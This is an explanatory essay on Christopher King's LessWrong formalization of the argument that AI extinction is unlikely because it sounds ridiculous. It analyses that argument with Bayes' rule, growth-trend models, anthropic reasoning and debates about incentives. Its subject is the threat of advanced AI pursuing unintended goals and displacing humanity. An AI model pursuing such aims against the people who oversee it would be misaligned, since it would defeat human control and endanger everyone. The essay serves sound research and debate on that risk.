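# The argument that AI extinction is too ridiculous to be likely: Christopher King's formalization and Vojtěch Kovařík's work on a related argument

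## The argument, and who formalized it

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, because a system far more capable than people might pursue aims that its makers never intended and that leave no room for humans. Many people who hear this laugh or say it sounds like science fiction, without offering a counter-argument. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger described a White House press conference where someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not hold back her laughter. Krueger, an AI researcher, did not think the worry was crazy.

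Christopher King examined this reaction in *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, posted on 3 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. By June 2025 the post had 48 points and 17 comments. King knew of good technical criticism of the case for AI x-risk, but he thought some of the best of it mostly supports greater uncertainty. Someone who doubts several steps of the case might lower their estimate of catastrophe from 90% to 30%, which is still an emergency. King believes people rely on a gut reaction, which he calls the "it is ridiculous" argument, to reach a probability so low that other disasters look more pressing. He cites no survey for this, and there are surely exceptions, such as an engineer with technical grounds for thinking that nobody can build the machines in question, but it is a plausible description of how most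 confident sceptics talk.

Christopher King wrote the post, not Vojtěch Kovařík. Kovařík has a background in mathematics and game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and now works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In 2024 he examined a related argument, that a danger nobody can demonstrate rigorously is probably not real. He posts on the forum as VojtaKovarik, but none of his posts there are about the argument King formalized.

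### What King holds, and what "formalize" means

King initially suspected that the argument was a fallacy, but came to call it "extremely strong". He still finds the case for x-risk stronger, or at least equally strong, and in the comments he put the risk itself at about 60%. He assumes the argument has flaws, since trends do stop and science fiction does sometimes come true, but writes, "I do not quite know what these flaws are yet." He therefore sets out the argument without claiming to refute it, and asks other people to attack it.

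To make progress, he suggests collecting historical cases in which people dismissed something as ridiculous and checking how often they were right. He guesses that they did pretty well, and that the cases where they were wrong would persuade many people to look harder at AI. The post contains no such count, so the "extremely strong" verdict is based only on reasoning.

"Formalize" promises more than it delivers for a reader used to mathematics. The post has one graph and no equations, and it proves nothing. What King does is restate a feeling as a set of claims about probability, in ordinary words, so that someone can disagree with a particular claim and not just with a mood. He gives the parts to two invented characters: Bob is sceptical of AI x-risk, and Alice argues for it. Bob has five arguments, which people tend to run together:

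1. The total value of what humans consume has risen for some 12,000 years, and since extinction would end that trend, the trend is evidence against extinction.
2. Even very good theories have often failed in ways their supporters did not foresee, so Alice's theory of why AI is dangerous may fail too.
3. Among the ideas that reach Bob, those that also occur in science fiction are worse on average, because a bad idea with no story attached would probably never have reached him.
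4. Alice stands to gain if Bob believes her, so he should discount what she tells him.
5. Most discussion of AI x-risk takes place online, where negativity has a large advantage.

Of these, the growth trend is why Bob starts out believing that the future will probably go well for humans. The other four are reasons for Alice's case to move him less than its quality would suggest. Probability theory has a standard way of separating a starting belief from the strength of new evidence, and King draws on it when he writes of "priors" and of "updating" them.

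### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 1:4. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, governs how those odds should change when a new piece of evidence comes in:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the claim before considering the evidence. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

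Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives the example of an imaginary disease that 20 of 100 students have, so the prior odds that any one student is sick are 1:4. A test strip turns black for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a black strip is 3:1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. Counting students gives the same answer, since 18 of the 42 students with black strips are sick. A student with a black strip is therefore more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test detects 90% of the sick students.

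The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio. A strip that turned black for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would be just as strong evidence. If it turned black equally often in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the result would be worthless. Scott Alexander relies on this last case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on why he won't accept a new history of the Bronze Age from a persuasive amateur. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is true, so he can agree that it makes complete sense and still not change his mind.

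In Bob's case, the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the evidence is some feature of that claim or of the people who make it, such as the claim sounding absurd or resembling a film. Such a feature counts against the claim only if it is more common among false claims than among true ones, so the question for each of the five arguments is whether its feature is more common among false claims, and by how much.

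The difficulty is in deciding how much sounding ridiculous should lower a forecast's probability. Suppose that 60% of false forecasts sound ridiculous and 20% of true ones do. Hearing that a forecast sounds ridiculous then carries a likelihood ratio of 1:3, so a person who began at even odds should end at 25%. That is a real change, but far from dismissal. To get from even odds to one chance in a thousand, the person would need a ratio of 1:999. Even if every false forecast had sounded ridiculous, no more than about one true forecast in a thousand could have sounded so, which is doubtful given how people once talked about flight and space travel. Someone who ends at one in a thousand has therefore started below even odds or multiplied the ratios for several such features, and King's Bob does both.

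Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the features are independent of one another among true claims and also among false ones. Five such features with a ratio of 1:3 each would give 1:243. But if Alice spends her days online partly because her donors are there, Bob's fourth and fifth arguments overlap, and he would be counting some of the same evidence twice. King assigns no numbers to any of the features, so his post leaves open how strong the five are together.

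Bayes' rule also guards against the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of swapping the two halves of a conditional probability, which the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science warns about in *3.11 Bayes’ rule*. Even if most false prophecies sound absurd, it doesn't follow that most absurd-sounding prophecies are false. That also depends on how many true prophecies sound absurd and how many prophecies are true to begin with. The same text adds that the rule removes subjectivity from the updating but not from the starting odds. Bob and Alice can therefore agree on every ratio and still end up with very different odds.

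### Absurdity before King

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the best-known believers in AI doom, discussed the general habit before King did, in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people use in place of a full examination. The absurdity heuristic, as Yudkowsky describes it, is to judge an event less probable the more it departs from what is typical. This usually gives the right answer, for example that eggs will not unscramble themselves and water will not flow uphill.

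Yudkowsky names three situations in which it misleads. The first is when a person knows the underlying laws and should trust them over appearances. Most things fall, for example, but anyone who can do the calculation knows that a helium balloon will rise. The second is a more general form of the first, in which someone has abstract evidence, such as study results, but ignores it because the conclusion looks silly. The third is when surface appearances change over the period in question, as he thinks they usually do over fifty years or so. His historical example is Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who was accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that a human voice would cross the Atlantic by radio before many years had passed.

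The point about changing surfaces applies to AI fairly directly, so it helps Alice more than the balloon does. A physicist can calculate how fast the balloon will rise and then watch it do so, whereas Alice has a theory of how future machines will behave, and Bob doubts that this theory deserves the standing of a physical law.

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that over the last few centuries the heuristic did worse than "maximum entropy", which means spreading one's belief evenly and admitting ignorance. A commenter under the post objected that this judges the heuristic by a selected sample, because people remember the absurd things that happened and forget the far larger number that did not. The commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come true or nearly so, and thought the heuristic was much better than ignorance. Another commenter replied that calling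 a prediction absurd is still risky. If "absurd" means a probability of 1%, but one in ten such predictions comes true, then the forecaster gave the one that came true a tenth of the probability that someone who said 10% would have given it. The slightly better forecasts on the other nine do not make up for this.

Both commenters have a point. The usual logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster more steeply the less probability he gave to what then happened. Under this score, a person who says 1% to every absurd-sounding forecast does worse than a person who says 50% to all of them only if more than about 15% come true. Yudkowsky gives examples but no count of how many came true, so his historical claim is unproven. But the person who says 1% can score comfortably better than the person who says 50% and still be badly overconfident.

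The first commenter later clarified the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of "absurd". It can mean that a claim seems implausible on its surface, or that its probability is tiny, under one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, but in the commenter's view it can never by itself justify such a low probability for a forecast about the distant future. The everyday reaction to AI x-risk is weak on this point, because people go from "that sounds absurd" to "that will not happen" without an argument connecting the two. King's five arguments are an attempt to supply one.

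Krueger had taken up the AI case in particular in 2019. Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, wanted to explain why so many machine-learning researchers gave the subject no thought, and he granted that they might be partly right. Nobody can study every alarming idea, so people need quick tests of which ones to study at all, and the case for AI takeover fails many good ones. He listed eight:

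- The people who raise the concern are outsiders and not experts.
- Alarm about new technology has a poor record.
- Nobody has a concrete account of how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes straight out of science fiction.
- Nobody can test it empirically.
- It is too extreme.
- It does not match a researcher's own experience of AI systems, which in 2019 were "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off to work on usefully.

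Krueger wrote these in the voice of someone who had barely encountered the subject, and he said that several rest on misunderstandings. The one about outsiders is false, since a number of experts had voiced the concern by then. A commenter, self-described as one of the more senior researchers in AI safety, found the list unhelpful because it presented weak versions of the tests in place of strong ones. The one about testability, for instance, combines a serious difficulty (research goes badly without quick feedback) with a bad rule (believe only what someone has already verified), which would forbid any view about the future. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, carried a more favourable opinion on the Alignment Forum, where Krueger's list first appeared. Its writer knew the arguments for AI risk but still found six of the eight tests, all except those about outsiders and science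 fiction, compelling enough to become distinctly more sceptical.

Krueger and King use similar material for different purposes. Krueger's tests are for deciding whether to spend an afternoon on an idea, and he thought that a researcher who hears a well-made case from a respected colleague should not refuse to consider it. King asks what probability Bob should end up with, which is harder to get from a rule of thumb. A test can be a sensible guide to what to read even if its likelihood ratio is only 1:2 or 1:3. Some reactions provide no evidence at all. An AI researcher who hears that his or her life's work endangers the world would feel discomfort whether the danger was real or not. Another commenter proposed adding this discomfort to Krueger's list, and a reply objected that it did not belong on a list of *good* heuristics.

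## Human progress as evidence, and the failure of clever theories

Leaving history aside, Bob is pessimistic. He reasons that matter can be arranged in a vast number of ways and that hardly any of them include people, so most possible futures have no humans. King's examples of what might fill those futures are paperclips, diamonds and randomness. In King's account, Bob comes to believe that things will probably go well because human consumption has risen for 12,000 years. All sorts of disasters have failed to stop that rise, so Bob expects it to continue and the future to contain plenty of things that humans like.

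Most people have only a vague sense of this progress, but King's post describes it more exactly. He writes that consumption seems to follow a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A power law forms a straight line on a graph when both axes are logarithmic, and King jokes that Bob has "the gods of straight lines" on his side.

### A line that stops at 2047

The graph almost certainly comes from David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) plots gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

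Exponential growth does not describe this history, because the growth rate has itself risen as the economy got bigger. The equation that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes as his starting point allows for that:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output, t is time, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b were zero, the rate would be constant and growth would be exponential. With b above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the solution is

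Y = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

where T is a date that depends on the constants and on the starting level of output. Taking logarithms turns this into

log Y = −(1/b) log(T − t) − (1/b) log(ab)

which is a straight line with slope −1/b, provided the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the years remaining until T. As t approaches T, the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero and output goes to infinity. Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, so output rises more than sixtyfold each time the remaining years shrink by a factor of ten. His line reaches $500 trillion ten years before T and about $31 quadrillion one year before.

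In King's graph, T is 2047. Roodman got this year by adding random shocks to the equation, fitting it to the data, and calculating the median date at which output becomes infinite, starting from 2019. The 95% confidence range is 16 years either way. Other choices of sample give dates between 2041 and 2060. Using only data up to 2000 gives 2031, which is 16 years earlier than the estimate using data up to 2019.

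King concedes in a footnote that the model makes no prediction for 2047 or any later year. Its horizontal axis contains only times before 2047, so Bob's line never reaches that year, however far he extends it. This matters because the trend was the only thing that overcame Bob's bleak prior. A commenter pointed out that the formula yields imaginary numbers after 2047, so Bob ought to expect something completely unprecedented in less than thirty years. A reply suggested that output might behave like Moore's law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips, and keep growing absurdly until it meets a physical limit. Output would then stay finite, but an economy limited only by the speed of light would still not be business as usual.

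Roodman does not believe in the infinity, which he thinks shows that the model leaves out something that will start to matter. If the old pattern continues, he expects some kind of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He also tried a version in which economic activity uses up natural resources. In that version output shoots up and then collapses to zero, so a model of this kind can match all of the past growth and still end in collapse.

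King's fallback is that ordinary people don't have equations in mind, only the idea that "human civilization gets bigger". That idea doesn't stop applying at a particular date, but it is much weaker evidence. In the thread, a defender of the trend argued that the trend deserves great weight because a quantity is so unlikely to stay on a line by chance. If Bob relies on that argument, he can't also discard the line when it reaches 2047.

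### How well the line fits

The equation fits recent data poorly. It gives a growth rate of 1/[b(T − t)] at time t, which is about 6.5% a year for 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. When Roodman fitted his model only to the data before each point, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were surprisingly high and the four values since 1990 were surprisingly low. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise puts growth over the last half-century far behind the long-run trend.

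The ancient population figures are themselves in doubt. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced one influential set of estimates for 10,000–400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend, and a one-off jump fits at least as well. A commenter agreed that the early data are too noisy to use, but argued that steady acceleration is the simpler hypothesis and fits the data after 1500 better. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, when any value above zero still leads to infinity.

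World population once followed a similar curve but no longer does. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the population figures and, partly as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020, as Roodman notes, the rate had fallen by half. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that von Foerster's curve fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Population has since grown more slowly than the curve predicts, and Yakovenko's own fit has it peaking around 2030.

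Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) offers an explanation, which he credits largely to conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people, and this loop kept speeding up. It broke in the twentieth century, when families began having fewer children than they could feed. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) also cites this change in family size to explain why growth per person in the richest economies has been constant for 150 years. But Alexander adds that AI could close the loop again, since money would buy more AI systems, which would do more research. One LessWrong reader thought his essay and Open Philanthropy's work together made a solid case that "the gods of straight lines" have chosen this century for the upheaval.

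So the precise form of the trend is little use to Bob. If it holds, it implies an enormous disruption within a few decades, and if it has already failed, he has no trend line to extend. He can still make the looser observation that people have grown richer and more numerous over a very long time and through many disasters.

### What the trend says about humans

Even a perfect fit to the past would not establish Bob's conclusion. To use Bayes' rule, he has to compare how probable 12,000 years of growth would be if AI were going to destroy humanity in, say, 2040, with how probable it would be if AI were not. The two probabilities are about the same, because Alice expects growth to produce the dangerous machines and to continue right up to the catastrophe. The record is strong evidence against the idea that the world drifts at random, and it also counts against disasters that could have struck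 in any century. But it hardly helps Bob choose between "growth, then more growth" and "growth, then AI catastrophe". He may reasonably prefer the first because it is simpler, but then his reason is its simplicity, and the length of the trend adds little.

A commenter also questioned what the line measures, arguing that the graph supports only a future with "lots of things that are designed or made on purpose", which could include solar-system-sized machines that make paperclips. Bob can answer that King defined the trend as what *humans* consume. But Roodman's data are for production, and the two rose together while people were the only ones producing and consuming, so the graph doesn't separate them. Roodman himself imagines that in a century AI systems doing the economic accounts might count the welfare of artificial minds as part of gross world product, in which case the line could keep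 rising after humans went extinct.

Another commenter reached the same conclusion through the word "descendants". Nearly everyone who contributed to the graph is dead, and the world that continued suited their most capable descendants. If an AI with its own goals counts as a descendant, the trend could continue with the AI in charge, which the commenter did not find reassuring. Bob may well reject that use of the word, but nothing in the graph supports his meaning over the commenter's, because each generation did replace the last.

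Someone in the thread also objected that progress tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential until it levels off, as the clock speed of processors did. That would end the trend of exponential growth, but it hardly helps Alice's case, because a civilisation can stop growing without going extinct.

### Choosing what to compare humanity with

A commenter warned that arguments from history turn into "reference class tennis", where each side picks the comparison that suits it. Bob compares this century with earlier centuries of growth. Alice could reply that every past civilisation has collapsed, or that almost every species has died out. The commenter's strongest example was that every other species of the genus *Homo* is gone, most often because of another *Homo* species. Researchers still dispute the causes of those extinctions. The commenter granted that these examples make doom look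 less unusual but don't point to AI in particular.

One person replied that the choice of comparison was not so arbitrary. Judging by extinct species and fallen civilisations, they argued, humanity should still have at least a thousand years, and perhaps a million, so it would make sense to save money now and do AI safety research later, when it is cheaper. This is a good answer to anyone who uses those comparisons to argue that doom is near. But a thousand years of expected survival implies a risk of very roughly 10% per century, and a million years implies one in ten thousand, so the result depends almost entirely on which comparison is used. And apart from the *Homo* example, none of these classes contains a species that shared its planet with something more capable than itself, which is the situation Alice is worried about.

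### Survivors and the deadly coin

Another commenter called the trend "essentially worthless" because of the anthropic shadow. This is the idea that a record of survival is no evidence that the danger was small, because any civilisation able to look back on its record must have survived, whether it was safe or lucky.

King rejected this idea in a later post, *Anthropically Blind* (2023). He agrees that people have no experience of situations in which they died, but denies that this changes how they should weigh evidence. His example is a coin with sides marked 0 and 1, which is equally likely to be fair or to always land on 0. If it lands on 1, the player dies. Before each flip, the player states the probability of a 1, and a friend called Timmy gets more cookies for a more accurate forecast, whether or not the player lives.

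Suppose the coin has come up zero seven times. A fair coin does this only once in 128 attempts, while the harmless coin always does. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 128:1 that the coin is harmless, and the chance of a one on the next flip is 1 in 258. A believer in the shadow would still give each type a probability of 50%, arguing that the player could not have seen anything else, and would put the chance of a one at 25%. King shows that a player who chose a policy before the game to get Timmy the most cookies would use the 1 in 258 figure. He therefore treats "humanity 1, x-risk 0" as ordinary evidence.

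A commenter tried to defend the anthropic shadow with the example of a revolver that holds one bullet in an unknown number of chambers. The commenter argued that surviving a round teaches the player nothing, since only a survivor could use the lesson. King answered that the survivor has learned that there is more than one chamber, and the commenter granted this "but no more". However, survival is also evidence about how many chambers there are. A player survives a round five times out of six with six chambers and half the time with two, so survival favours six chambers over two by 5:3.

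Later philosophical work agrees with King on the main point. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the fact that we could not discover an extinction in our own past does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that uncertainty about how a case was selected works the same way whether or not the case is an observer.

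The objection from the shadow therefore doesn't justify throwing out Bob's evidence, but a different coin game in the same comments raises a stronger objection. The game has several coins, one of which the player cannot see. Zeros on the visible coins are good news about those coins but no evidence about the hidden one. Similarly, thousands of years without extinction are good evidence that famines and plagues rarely cause human extinction, but AI did not exist for nearly all of that time, so Bob has very little evidence about the danger from AI.

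### When a clever theory fails

Bob's second argument is that good theories often fail. He concedes that trends do break and that Alice has good technical reasons to think AI will break this one. Alice can also reply that if her theory fails, AI might still be disastrous for some other reason. In King's telling, Bob answers that the growth trend makes safety the default and that Alice has no comparable trend towards doom. If anything, AI has become more useful to people over time.

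King put numbers on this in the comments. On Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how AI will develop, he thought the risk would be something like 99%. Allowing for the ways in which theories go wrong, he came down to about 60%, made up of a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and a 40% chance that Yudkowsky is wrong but catastrophe comes by another route. If Yudkowsky has a 20% chance of being right, he has an 80% chance of being wrong, and 40% is half of 80%. King was therefore giving even odds of catastrophe in the case where the theory fails. Writing q for the chance of catastrophe in that case, the sum is

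total risk = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × q

The total is 60% if q is 50%, 28% if q is 10%, and 21% if q is 1%. Most of King's estimate comes from q, and the failure of a theory does not by itself determine q. The growth trend was supposed to make q small. Without the trend, Bob returns to his original prior, under which most futures contain no humans, and refuting Alice would not reassure him. King says this in his footnote. The second argument therefore inherits the weaknesses of the first, and King's choice of 50% suggests that he gave the trend little weight.

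On these figures, Bob is also far from dismissing the danger. Even if q is zero, a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right leaves a 20% risk. To lower the risk to one in a thousand, Bob would have to give Yudkowsky's theory no more than about a one in a thousand chance of being right. "Good theories are hit and miss" would justify that only if good theories were wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

One commenter disliked the whole approach. On Yudkowsky's view, an error about how intelligence works is much more likely to make the problem harder than easier, so the mere possibility of error is not reassuring. The commenter thought Alice should worry instead that there are several ways to analyse the problem and only one of them gives near-certain doom. This improves on King's calculation because it replaces the single category "wrong" with rival methods, each of which needs its own estimate and a justification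 for it.

### Marx, Malthus and the missing count

The thread's example of a failed theory is Marxism. One commenter wrote that the arguments that capitalism would collapse were "probably very strong and intuitive", but they "lost to the ...". Another participant replied that those arguments had always sounded vague, and reasonably asked for one that would have seemed persuasive at the time. Marxism suits Bob's case because it was an elaborate theory with many able followers, and it predicted that capitalism would destroy itself. But someone who already knows that the prediction failed is badly placed to judge how strong the arguments were, and the word "probably" suggests that nobody had checked. One failure chosen from memory also does not show how often such theories fail.

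King had looked for such a rate in *Accuracy of arguments that are seen as ridiculous* (2023), hoping to estimate how likely an argument like Yudkowsky's was to be right. He asked LessWrong readers for past arguments that most people found ridiculous, even though the case for them was solid and the replies were poor. He asked them to hide the outcomes so that he could guess without the benefit of hindsight.

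Several of the answers favour Bob. Thomas Malthus argued that population would always outrun food. One reader said the objections amounted to "somehow it will be fine", and it was fine once families became smaller. Bertrand Russell argued in 1961 that nuclear weapons left humanity a choice between extinction, barbarism and a world government. None of the three has happened, and anyone who bet on the status quo from gut instinct would have won. One participant worried that this example is biased by the anthropic shadow, since nobody would be around to discuss it if humanity had gone extinct. Another replied that people could have survived barbarism or a world government, and the survivors can see that neither happened.

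Other readers listed ideas that once sounded absurd but turned out to be true, including germ theory, plate tectonics and a sun-centred solar system, along with failures such as cold fusion. Nobody in the thread counted how often absurd-sounding ideas turn out to be true, and lists drawn from memory cannot show that. A proper test would collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out, have people who don't know the outcomes rate how absurd each one sounds and how good the argument for it was, and then check which came true. Neither of King's threads contains such a test.

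The closest parallel to AI that readers offered was the worry that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Most people would have found this absurd, and it was wrong. But the worry came from a calculation, and a second calculation resolved it. Most of the few people who could do either calculation were building the bomb.

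## Distrust of the source, and when it stops counting

Bob's other three arguments are about how the idea of AI catastrophe reached him. He knows it from films and novels, he hears it from people who gain if he believes it, and most of the discussion takes place online.

### Ideas that make good stories

In *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, King calls science fiction a pretty good guide to the future, since earlier stories anticipated much of later progress. But he argues that fiction affects which ideas reach Bob. A bad idea usually needs a story to spread it, while a good one may reach him on its merits. So when Bob learns that an idea comes from fiction, he has an explanation other than merit for why he heard of it. Statisticians call this kind of selection effect Berkson's paradox.

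Take 1,000 ideas, of which 10% are good and 10% appear in fiction, with no connection between the two. Suppose Bob hears of every idea that is good, in fiction, or both.

| | In fiction | Not in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 90 |
| Bad | 90 | 810 (Bob never hears of these) |

Bob hears of 190 ideas, and 100 of them, or 53%, are good. Of the 100 that come from fiction, only 10 are good. Every bad idea he hears comes from fiction, but only one in ten of the good ones does. Learning that an idea comes from fiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1:10, which lowers his odds that the idea is good from 10:9 to 1:9.

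That is a steep fall, but it stops at 10%, the share of good ideas among all 1,000 before filtering. Finding the idea in a film only cancels the extra credence Bob gave it for having reached him. If he never gave AI catastrophe extra credence for being widely discussed, he has no reason to lower his estimate when he sees it in a film.

The effect also depends on Bob not knowing how the idea reached him. Later in the month of King's post, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If Bob first heard the idea there, he knows that it could reach him without a film. The signatories may be wrong, but Bob then needs a reason to doubt them.

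A commenter under King's post objected on different grounds, arguing that if fiction picks up ideas because they look cool, and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, Bob should not change his estimate at all. The table also assumes that looking cool is unrelated to coming true, but Bob's estimate still drops because King starts from the 53% for an idea that has already reached Bob, while the commenter starts from the 10% for an idea nobody has filtered. The commenter is right, though, that fiction's record determines Bob's final estimate. If 30% of fictional ideas were good, he would end at 30%, and if 1% were, at 1%.

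Nobody seems to have measured that record for plots. The closest study is *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), which scored predictions from the nonfiction of three mid-century science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and found that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". *The track record of futurists seems fine*, by the person who commissioned the work, explains that these writers were chosen because they had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about them with some care, and were not famous merely for having been right. The last condition matters because choosing people known for correct predictions would inflate the success rate. Still, the study gives Bob evidence about the judgement of science-fiction writers rather than the accuracy of their plots, which have to entertain in a way that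 forecasts do not.

The commenter gave examples on both sides, since jetpacks and flying cars never became practical despite repeated attempts, while tablets did. Stories also influence what engineers try to build, which makes any count of hits and misses harder to interpret. The commenter thought that films about AI had mostly borrowed from human history, with machines standing in for the oppressed or the oppressor. This makes the machines too human, but the commenter thought it still captured something true about conflict between the strong and the weak.

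### What Alice stands to gain

Alice has a motive to convince Bob whether or not she is right. She gains status and donations when he believes her, even if the danger is small, and his belief might help to keep her alive if it is large. King suspects that she may be a "clever arguer", someone who picks the conclusion first and then presents only what supports it.

Her motive alone is hardly evidence against the danger, because she would have it whether or not the danger were real. But it does weaken her testimony. An honest investigator finds a strong case more often when the claim is true, while a skilled enough advocate can produce one either way. If she is such an advocate, Bob learns nothing from hearing her case and should return to his earlier view.

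King also says that Alice's argument might even count against x-risk if it leaves Bob unsatisfied. This is correct if Bob had reason to expect a better one. Suppose a strong argument would appear 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A weak argument would then appear 20% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1:3. If Bob starts at 10%, a weak argument moves his odds from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 3.6%. A strong argument would double his odds to 2:9, or about 18%.

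These figures apply if Bob has heard the best case anyone can make. If he heard the argument from a friend who would garble it seven times out of ten whether or not it was true, the friend's poor explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Bob should stay at 10%. Many people first hear about the subject this way. King has seen people on the other side make the same mistake of judging a view by its advocates, when they turn others against AI progress by pointing out how insane its most enthusiastic supporters sound.

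### Who profits from fear

King reports a version of this suspicion that involves much more money. He says Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, has theorized that belief in AI x-risk benefits AI companies because it encourages investors to pay to stay ahead of the competition. He adds that she "seems to imply" that donations to effective altruism, a movement for doing good as efficiently as possible, have bought the appearance of a grass-roots discussion.

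Gebru's own statements support the first half better than the second. On 31 March 2023, a month before King's post, she and three co-authors answered an open letter that had cited their work in calling for a pause in AI research. They complained mainly about where the letter directed attention. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as objecting to "fearmongering and AI hype" that draws attention to imaginary digital minds. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms of AI "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy it.

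A later paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres groups effective altruism with several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they argue that current and former billionaires have given these movements tens of billions of dollars, and that this has motivated much of the work on building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On that account, the donors are funding what they believe in, which differs from a company staging a panic. The closest match to King's description is a more recent post by Gebru. As paraphrased in Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), she criticized Senator Bernie Sanders and argued that presenting AI as a god or a devil markets the companies that make it.

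Other people now make the marketing argument too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a frightening anecdote about GPT-4 that OpenAI published without the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The article suggests that a company might volunteer such a story because awe is better advertising than any it could buy. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* add that talk of apocalypse distracts from damage the companies are already doing.

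In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tested this family of claims by writing out three sceptical arguments from the popular media as premises and conclusions and judging each step. According to one, which they call the Distraction Argument, talk of x-risk feeds investment, lets executives dominate policy, and draws attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that x-risk talk caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also note that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A firm that wanted to advertise the danger would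 have had little reason to do this.

Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so Bob may want to apply his discount here too. But he can check the tobacco comparison without trusting anyone. Its weakness is that power is a selling point for AI but not for cigarettes. Calling an AI system "dangerously capable" is therefore partly a boast, and a company could want investors to hear it but not regulators.

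Even if Gebru is right about who profits, they could profit whether or not the danger is real. Her argument gives Bob a reason to discount a chief executive's warning, but a much weaker reason to discount one from an academic with no shares. People who deny the risk have interests too. Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite among the sceptics, was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed speculative predictions about AI. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong list of reasons not to worry, mentions alignment researchers who want funding and corporations that want hype, but also activists who want to draw attention away from certain AI issues. If Bob discounts everyone with a stake, he is left with roughly the estimate he started from.

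King gives Bob's last argument, about online negativity, one sentence and no evidence. It resembles the point about fiction, because alarming ideas spread easily online whether or not they are sound. So the amount of alarm Bob sees there should not sway him much, but that is not evidence about the quality of any particular argument.

### Once Bob has read the arguments

The main reply in the thread was that King's heuristics matter only at the start. One commenter thought they were good for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but that the technical arguments should "(mostly) screen off the heuristics" once someone is debating those arguments at length. One piece of evidence screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant. For instance, a stranger's reputation helps in guessing whether their proof is correct, but hardly matters to someone who has checked the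 proof. Another commenter accepted the heuristics for a first pass, but was annoyed when people treated them as conclusive instead of engaging with the case.

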